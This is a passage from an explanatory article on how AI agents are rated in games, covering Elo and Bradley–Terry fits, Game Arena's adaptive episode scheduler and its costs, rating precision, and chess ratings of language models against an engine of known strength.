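Regret is the extra loss from learning the model while making predictions. A flexible model can have a smaller first term, but its regret is larger because it has more parameters to learn. For Elo with a suitably shrinking K, the average regret per game is at most proportional to $\sqrt{N/T}$ for $N$ players and $T$ games. This bound holds even when the Elo model is false and players' skills change.

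The results support the explanation, but they don't always favor plain Elo. In online Go, the method with several numbers beat Elo, but TrueSkill, which like Elo gives each player a single skill estimate, beat both. The advantage in sparse data therefore belongs to one-number ratings in general. Hearthstone, with 27 deck types and plenty of games for each pair, is the clearest case where a richer model won. Chatbot Arena has about as many games per pair, but the methods performed almost equally well there.

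Simulations with known win probabilities showed the same pattern. Tang and his co-authors simulated 100,000 games among either 1,000 or 100 players whose results didn't follow the Elo model. Elo predicted better than richer models with 1,000 players, when each pair played an average of 0.2 games, but richer models could overtake it with 100 players and about 20 games per pair. The methods that predicted well also tended to order pairs correctly.

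The two sets of findings are compatible because Bertrand and colleagues tested nearly complete tables of win rates, whereas most of Tang, Wang and Jin's data sets have far fewer games than possible pairs. Elo is a sensible choice when most pairs of agents have never played each other, but its errors matter more when every pair has played many times. The Ludo simulation had thousands of games per pair, enough to measure each pair's win rate to within about half a percentage point. Publishing those win rates beside the seven ratings would show whether any bots beat one another in a circle, and whether any bot ranks above another that usually beats it.

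## How many games do current rankings of AI agents use?

Current rankings use from about 30 to more than 10,000 games per agent. Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and Kaggle run for language models, is at the upper end. By 11 November 2026, its 39 models had played 147,015 episodes in total, with each model playing between 3,739 and 10,774. An episode is one complete game, except in poker, where it is a match of 100 hands.

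Plomecka and colleagues explain how the arena calculates ratings from these episodes and chooses which ones to play next. In five of the ten games, both players can see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. In Poker, Bargaining and Dark Hex (a connection game with hidden moves), players can't see some of the information. In the two team games, Word Association and Coin Game, copies of the same model play as partners.

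The arena fits Bradley–Terry ratings to all episodes at once. Each game has the same total weight in the overall leaderboard, so poker doesn't dominate just because it has the most episodes. To estimate error margins, the arena resamples the episodes 500 times, separately for each pair of models in each game, and refits the ratings each time.

*LLMsPark* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still uses online Elo, with a constant K of 32, to rate language models at games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the repeated Dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money, the 14 ratings have a standard deviation of 43 points. If there were no draws, luck alone would give equally skilled players a standard deviation of about 53 points at that K, so these ratings are weak evidence of any difference in skill.

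### How the scheduler chooses episodes

Game Arena sets a target number of episodes for each pair of models and lowers it once it is clear which model ranks higher. The scheduler updates these targets separately for each game, about every four minutes.

It first fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the finished episodes of that game, with a penalty on extreme ratings. The penalty amounts to assuming that true ratings have a standard deviation of 174 points around the average.

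The fit also gives the uncertainty of each rating gap. If $C$ is the approximate covariance matrix of the ratings, the gap $d_{ij}$ between models $i$ and $j$ has variance

$$V_{ij} = C_{ii} + C_{jj} - 2C_{ij}$$

and the confidence in their order is

$$q_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{|d_{ij}|}{\sqrt{V_{ij}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two models with equal ratings have a confidence of 0.5. Games against shared opponents reduce the uncertainty too, so a pair can reach high confidence after only a few direct games.

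The last step converts the confidence into a new target. Below 95%, the target $T$ stays as it is. Above 95%, it becomes

$$T_{\text{new}} = \left\lfloor \left(1 - x^3\right) T \right\rfloor, \qquad x = \frac{q - 0.95}{0.05}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a confidence of 98% and a target of 100 episodes, $x$ is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 and its cube is 0.216. The scheduler keeps 78.4% of the target, or 78 episodes. If 60 have already finished or are under way, it requests 18 more.

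| Confidence in the order | Rating gap in standard errors | Target, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 100 |
| 97.5% | 1.96 | 87 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 78 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 48 |
| 99.8% | 2.88 | 11 |

When the gap between two agents just passes the usual 95% test, at 1.96 standard errors, the rule still assigns the pair 87 of its 100 episodes. This caution helps limit false alarms from repeated checks. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again and the pair resumes play.

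The target number of episodes applies to each playing order separately, so a target of 20 allows each pair of models 40 episodes in total. In games where the side affects the chance of winning, the two models swap sides and replay the same random starting conditions. In Dark Hex, for example, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games.

### Episodes per pair and their cost

The table divides the arena's totals for episodes and spending by the number of pairs and episodes in each game.

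| Game | Maximum per pair | Average played per pair | Share of maximum | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40 | 12.4 | 31% | $8.26 |
| Checkers | 40 | 13.3 | 33% | $6.08 |
| Four in a Row | 80 | 21.8 | 27% | $3.62 |
| Dots and Boxes | 40 | 16.9 | 42% | $7.10 |
| Lines of Action | 40 | 14.0 | 35% | $6.63 |
| Poker | 200 | 79.2 | 40% | $34.82 |
| Dark Hex | 40 | 17.3 | 43% | $0.78 |
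| Bargaining | 80 | 39.6 | 50% | $0.56 |
| Word Association | 40 | 15.4 | 39% | $0.73 |
| Coin Game | 40 | 16.0 | 40% | $2.29 |

Poker pairs play about six times as many episodes as chess pairs, mainly because the maximum per pair is five times as high. Poker ratings are also closer together. The chess models span 1,648 points, while all but one of the 28 poker models are within about 250 points of one another.

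Across the ten games, pairs of agents within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their allowed episodes, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. With a maximum of 40 episodes, that is about 38 for a close pair and 6 for a lopsided one. Many of the close pairs probably stopped because they reached the maximum, since a direct match needs about 290 games to show a gap of 40 points.

Playing every scheduled pair to its maximum would have taken 384,200 episodes, so the scheduler saved 61.7% of the episodes. At list prices, the arena cost $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. Poker accounted for 72.5% of the spending because each side calls its model about 258 times per episode.

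Adding a model costs far less than rerunning the tournament. The 16 models that joined after the first release played 81,636 episodes and cost $639,000, an average of about 5,100 episodes and $40,000 each.

Part of the saving is due to an error in how the scheduler counted the team games. It recorded each two-against-two episode as four results, so it overstated the certainty of the results and stopped some pairs early. If the two team games had run to their maximum, the overall saving would have been 53.3%. Plomecka and colleagues project a saving of 58.9% with correct counting. The saving was 61.9% in the eight two-player games, which the error didn't affect.

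### How precise the ratings are

The 95% intervals for the overall ratings average 13.8 points wide, or about 7 points either way. The 95% margin for the gap between two models is about 10 points. With online ratings at K = 16, two models would have to be 103 points apart for the gap to exceed its 95% margin.

By this measure, the arena can separate 693 of its 741 pairs, but only 11 of the 38 pairs that are next to each other in the ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, 63 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon is only 5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

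Ratings for a single game are less precise. Chess models played about 450 episodes each on average, which would give an interval about 64 points wide if every game were evenly matched. Many games were lopsided, and most published chess intervals are 70 to 100 points wide. Poker models played about 2,140 episodes each on average, and their intervals are typically about 26 points wide.

The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because lopsided pairs play few episodes. If a pair has only one episode in a given playing order, every resample repeats that result. Pooling the two playing orders before resampling raised the intervals' average width from 13.8 to 14.6 points.

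A more serious problem is that a single rating covers ten different games. Gemini 4 Carbon is first overall but last of the 39 models in Dots and Boxes. Within individual games, the average gap between two models is 235 points, compared with 92 on the overall scale. The overall rating therefore depends on the choice of games and opponents.

The researchers removed each model in turn and simulated its return. When the simulation used the full record of games, it reproduced the published ratings. But when the simulated scheduler chose the games, the top three models finished 61 to 71 points below their published ratings. Luck explained at most 2.5 points of the gap. The simulated scheduler had cut back on lopsided games more than the live one did, and the extra weight on close games pulled the ratings toward the middle.

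A model's rating can also change when the model doesn't. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 points between the first release and November, although its entry in the arena was the same and the scale was anchored to the average of 15 unchanged models. Both ratings had margins of error below 9 points. In that time, the pool had gained 16 new models and new versions of eight others.

Those eight models had new harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and reads its moves. Their ratings all rose, by between 21 and 101 points. An agent's rating therefore measures the model and its harness together, and a new harness can affect the rating more than thousands of extra games.

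### Checking the scheduler against a full tournament

The arena's scheduler skipped some episodes, so there is no complete tournament to compare its current ratings with. A smaller check was possible with an earlier chess tournament, in which each of the 153 pairs among 18 models played 40 games, for a total of 6,120.

Plomecka and colleagues ran the scheduler on these recorded games. Whenever the scheduler assigned more games to a pair, they gave it that pair's next recorded results. They repeated this 200 times with the results in different orders, and compared the scheduler with a plan that gave every pair the same number of games.

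| | Scheduler | Equal games for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Games used | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Kendall correlation with the full ranking | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| Spearman correlation with the full ranking | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Pairs in a different order from the full ranking | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Same top five | 100% of runs | 54.5% of runs |
| Typical rating error | 36 points | 34 points |

The Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The Spearman correlation compares the models' rank numbers. With 24% of the games, the scheduler's ranking differed from the full tournament's on fewer than two of the 153 pairs, on average. The equal plan needed about 3,700 games to match the scheduler's Kendall correlation.

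The scheduler didn't make the ratings themselves more accurate. A plausible reason is that it schedules fewer games between mismatched models, and those games help measure how far apart strong and weak models are. It suits a leaderboard meant to put models in order better than one meant to give accurate rating gaps.

The scheduler was also no better at finding the winner. The full tournament put its top two models only 6.7 Elo points apart, with a 95% interval from −62 to 67, and the scheduler ranked the runner-up first in 77.5% of the runs. It may have been right to do so, since 6,120 games were too few to establish which model was stronger. A direct match would need about 10,000 games to show a gap of that size.

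### Simulated models with known skill

The researchers also tested the scheduler on 10 to 50 imaginary models, allowing 40 games per pair. The models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 220 points. The figures below for games per model come from dividing the researchers' totals.

| Models | Games, full tournament | Games, scheduler | Scheduler's games per model | Pairs in the true order, full tournament | Pairs in the true order, scheduler |
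|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,800 | 691 | 138 | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| 20 | 7,600 | 2,391 | 239 | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| 30 | 17,400 | 4,969 | 331 | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| 40 | 31,200 | 7,820 | 391 | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| 50 | 49,000 | 11,625 | 465 | 98.6% | 97.7% |

With 50 models, the full tournament used four times as many games as the scheduler and put about 12 more of the 1,225 pairs in the right order. The scheduler saved a larger share of games as the pool grew, rising from 62% to 76%, because more shared opponents make the gap between two models more certain. Each model still played more games in a larger pool, where neighbouring models are closer in strength.

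Once the scheduler's confidence in the order of a pair passed 95%, that order was right 99.87% of the time. But the simulated results followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the scheduler also assumes. The savings stayed between 70% and 77% when the researchers varied the spread of skill and added draws and a first-player advantage. These tests didn't include cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

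Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the targets and the cubic rule are practical choices. They didn't derive them from a power calculation, which would work out how many games it takes to detect the smallest gap that matters. In a direct match, 40 games can show a gap of about 108 points at the 95% level, 80 games a gap of 76, and 200 games a gap of 48. Games against shared opponents make smaller gaps detectable, but the design doesn't guarantee that any particular gap will be.

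They add that the scheduler plans each game separately, even though a dollar buys more than 60 times as many episodes of Bargaining as of poker. The recorded tournament also tested the scheduler on only one game.

### How quickly does a ranking become accurate?

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (January 2026) measures how ranking errors fall as results come in. In each round, a ranking method picks a task and two agents and receives a score for each agent. For Elo, the higher score counts as a win. The method then updates its ranking, which the researchers compare with a reference ranking.

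Their error measure combines two kinds of mistake. Suppose there are $m$ agents and the user cares about the top $k$. Let $I$ be the share of the true top $k$ that the method leaves out of its own top $k$, and $D$ the share of pairs among the true top $k$ that it puts in the wrong order. The error is

$$\frac{m-k}{m-1}\,I + \frac{k-1}{m-1}\,D$$

With eight agents and $k = 3$, the weights are 5/7 for selecting the right agents and 2/7 for ordering them. Leaving out one of the top three, with no other mistake, gives an error of 0.24. Finding the right three but swapping two neighbours gives 0.10. With $k = 8$, all the agents are selected, so only the order counts.

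The tables in the study report this error averaged over all 10,000 rounds, so methods that find a good ranking early do better. For example, with $k = 8$, a method that had half of all pairs in the wrong order for 120 rounds and a perfect ranking afterwards would have an average error of 0.006. Each agent has an average of 2,500 comparisons in 10,000 rounds.

The first test used eight agents and 50 synthetic tasks. The researchers drew a true overall order of the agents, then gave each task its own order. Each pair of agents that a task's order reversed made that order less likely, multiplying its probability by 0.3 in the easier setting and 0.6 in the harder one. The scores within each task were also noisy.

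The second test used eight players, including a human expert and a random player, on 57 Atari games. Its scores came from bell curves with the published means and standard deviations.

| Method | Synthetic, easier, top 3 | Synthetic, easier, all 8 | Synthetic, harder, top 3 | Atari, top 3 | Atari, all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Elo | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Online Elo | – | – | – | 0.037 | 0.013 |
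| Batch Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Online Soft Condorcet Optimization | – | – | – | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.242 | 0.260 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization gives each agent a rating, as Elo does, but adjusts the ratings to reduce a smoothed count of the pairwise results that the ranking contradicts. If one agent beats every other agent head to head, the ratings that minimize this count rank it first, which Elo doesn't guarantee.

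On the synthetic tasks, batch Elo had slightly lower errors than Soft Condorcet Optimization. On Atari, batch Elo's error was about 73% higher for the top three and 35% higher for the full order. The Atari comparison probably favours Soft Condorcet Optimization, however. Nobody knows the true order of the Atari players, so the researchers measured error against the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 separate game rankings, which is close to what the method is designed to find.

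Online Elo's errors on Atari were 13% to 15% higher than batch Elo's. In a separate synthetic test, online Elo correctly identified and ordered the top three agents in fewer than 10,000 rounds. With only eight agents, the leaders may be far enough apart that online noise matters little. Ranking dozens of similar models on a leaderboard is harder.

Ranking by average score was the best or close to the best method on the synthetic tasks but did very poorly on Atari, even after the researchers rescaled every game's scores to run from 0 to 100. An average depends on the size of each win, so a few games with huge score differences can outweigh many with small ones. Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization consider only which agent scored higher.

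### Thirty games against an engine of known strength

A small project can play its agent against opponents that already have ratings instead of running a tournament. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues first had 44 language models play 30 games each against a player that moved at random, then tested some of the better models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. Dragon's makers estimate that level 1 plays at about 250 on chess.com's rating scale and that each further level adds 125 points.

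The opponents' ratings $R_i$ stay fixed, so only the model's own rating $R$ is unknown. The researchers find it as US Chess does for newcomers, and its standard error has the same form as in a direct match:

$$\sum_i \left(S_i - E_i(R)\right) = 0, \qquad SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i E_i(1-E_i)}}$$

The researchers add 35 points to the models' Elo ratings because the models always played Black. They base this on White scoring 54% between equal players, but in the Elo formula a 54% score corresponds to an advantage of only 28 points.

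Thirty games between evenly matched agents give a standard error of 63 Elo points, so the 95% margin is 124 points either way. The table applies the formulas to the published scores.

| Model and reasoning effort | Games against the engine | Rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (low) | 197 | 758 | ±65 |
| Grok 3 Mini (high) | 169 | 456 | ±59 |
| o4-mini (medium) | 40 | 311 | ±108 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 38 | 211 | ±113 |
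| o4-mini (low) | 33 | 140 | ±129 |
| o3-mini (low) | 33 | −85 | ±192 |

These results clearly put o3 ahead of Grok 3 Mini. They don't establish that o4-mini is better than o3-mini at medium effort, because the 100-point gap has a margin of error of 156 points. The last model's margin is the widest because it scored only 10.6% against level 1, and games against a weaker opponent would have measured its skill more precisely.

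The 197 games for o3 cost about $1,600, at an average of $8.17 each. Reducing the margin of error to 7 points, as in Game Arena's overall ratings, would take about 9,400 games between equally strong players and cost about $77,000.

More games would help only if the engine's ratings were right, and o3's results suggest they are not. The next table compares o3's scores with those a rating of 758 predicts, and shows the rating that its score at each level would give on its own.

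| Engine level | Engine's rating | Actual score | Predicted score | Rating from this level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 81.8% | 93.8% | 546 |
| 2 | 375 | 72.7% | 88.1% | 580 |
| 3 | 500 | 75.8% | 78.3% | 733 |
| 4 | 625 | 68.2% | 63.7% | 793 |
| 5 | 750 | 71.9% | 46.1% | 948 |
| 10 | 1375 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 806 |

The model scored almost as well against level 5 as against level 1, although the engine's ratings for those levels differ by 500 points. A mismatch this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Grok 3 Mini shows a similar pattern, with separate ratings for each level that rise from 295 at level 1 to 594 at level 5.

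One possible cause is that the engine's lower levels are closer in strength than their labels suggest, at least against language models. Another is that the models lost some games for reasons unrelated to the opponent. Kolasani and colleagues counted a game as lost when a model took too long to reply, which happened with some OpenAI models. Such losses lower the score most against weak opponents, because the model would otherwise have won nearly all of those games.

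The 65-point margin of error for o3 is too small. It accounts for chance in the 197 games but not for error in the engine's ratings, and the choice of engine levels alone could move the result by up to 400 points. Matches between the engine's levels would show whether they really are 125 points apart, and would cost almost nothing because neither side needs a language model.
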